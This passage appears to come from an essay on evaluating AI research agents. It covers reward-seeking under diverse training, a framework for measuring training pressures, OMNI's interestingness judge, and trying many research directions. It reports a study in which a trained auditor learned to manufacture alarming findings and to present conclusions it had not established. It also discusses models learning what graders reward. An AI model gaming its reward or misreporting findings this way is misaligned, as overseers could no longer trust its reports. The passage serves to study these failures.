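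Testing under new conditions may even encourage reward-seeking if developers use the results as a training reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every environment, while a trick specific to one environment is useless in the next. Success in many conditions is therefore good evidence that a formula is a law, but an AI model may succeed in many conditions because it is good at working out what graders reward.

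This is still a hypothesis. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a framework for testing such claims, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Until such measurements settle the question, it seems wise to reserve some test conditions solely for evaluation.

### Open-ended research and scores for interest

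The rules also assume that someone can name a consequence to check. This is difficult in open-ended research, where the aim may be a new concept or a better question. An author can instead try to score how novel or interesting a result is, but novelty alone is easy to achieve, since a random formula of 100 symbols is almost certainly new.

OMNI, which Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune introduced in 2023, used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting when choosing what a learning agent should practise next. Choosing tasks only by how much the agent could learn from them had left many dull ones, such as slight variations on tasks it had already mastered. These variations are much like the square and the cube of an energy already found.

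OMNI used its judge only to choose what to practise. Rosu and Wang's first attempt at training an auditor shows what can happen when a system learns directly from such a judge. They rewarded the auditor for how concerning its findings looked, which is roughly what makes an audit interesting, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. Their second reward used models with a planted behaviour, so there was a right answer to find, but the auditor learned to present conclusions it had not established. Comparing two investigations of the same model was more robust because it cancels out whatever makes every investigation of that model look alarming. The comparison still relies on a judge that a persuasive report could mislead.

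Wen and colleagues question whether agents need a sense of what is interesting. They suggest that if good taste means picking directions that turn out well, trying many different directions may work just as well. Their results support this when the results can be scored afterwards to find the best one. Without such a score, trying many directions produces a wider range of results but no way to choose among them. Interestingness scores therefore seem better suited to deciding what an agent should try next than to deciding whether it has found anything.
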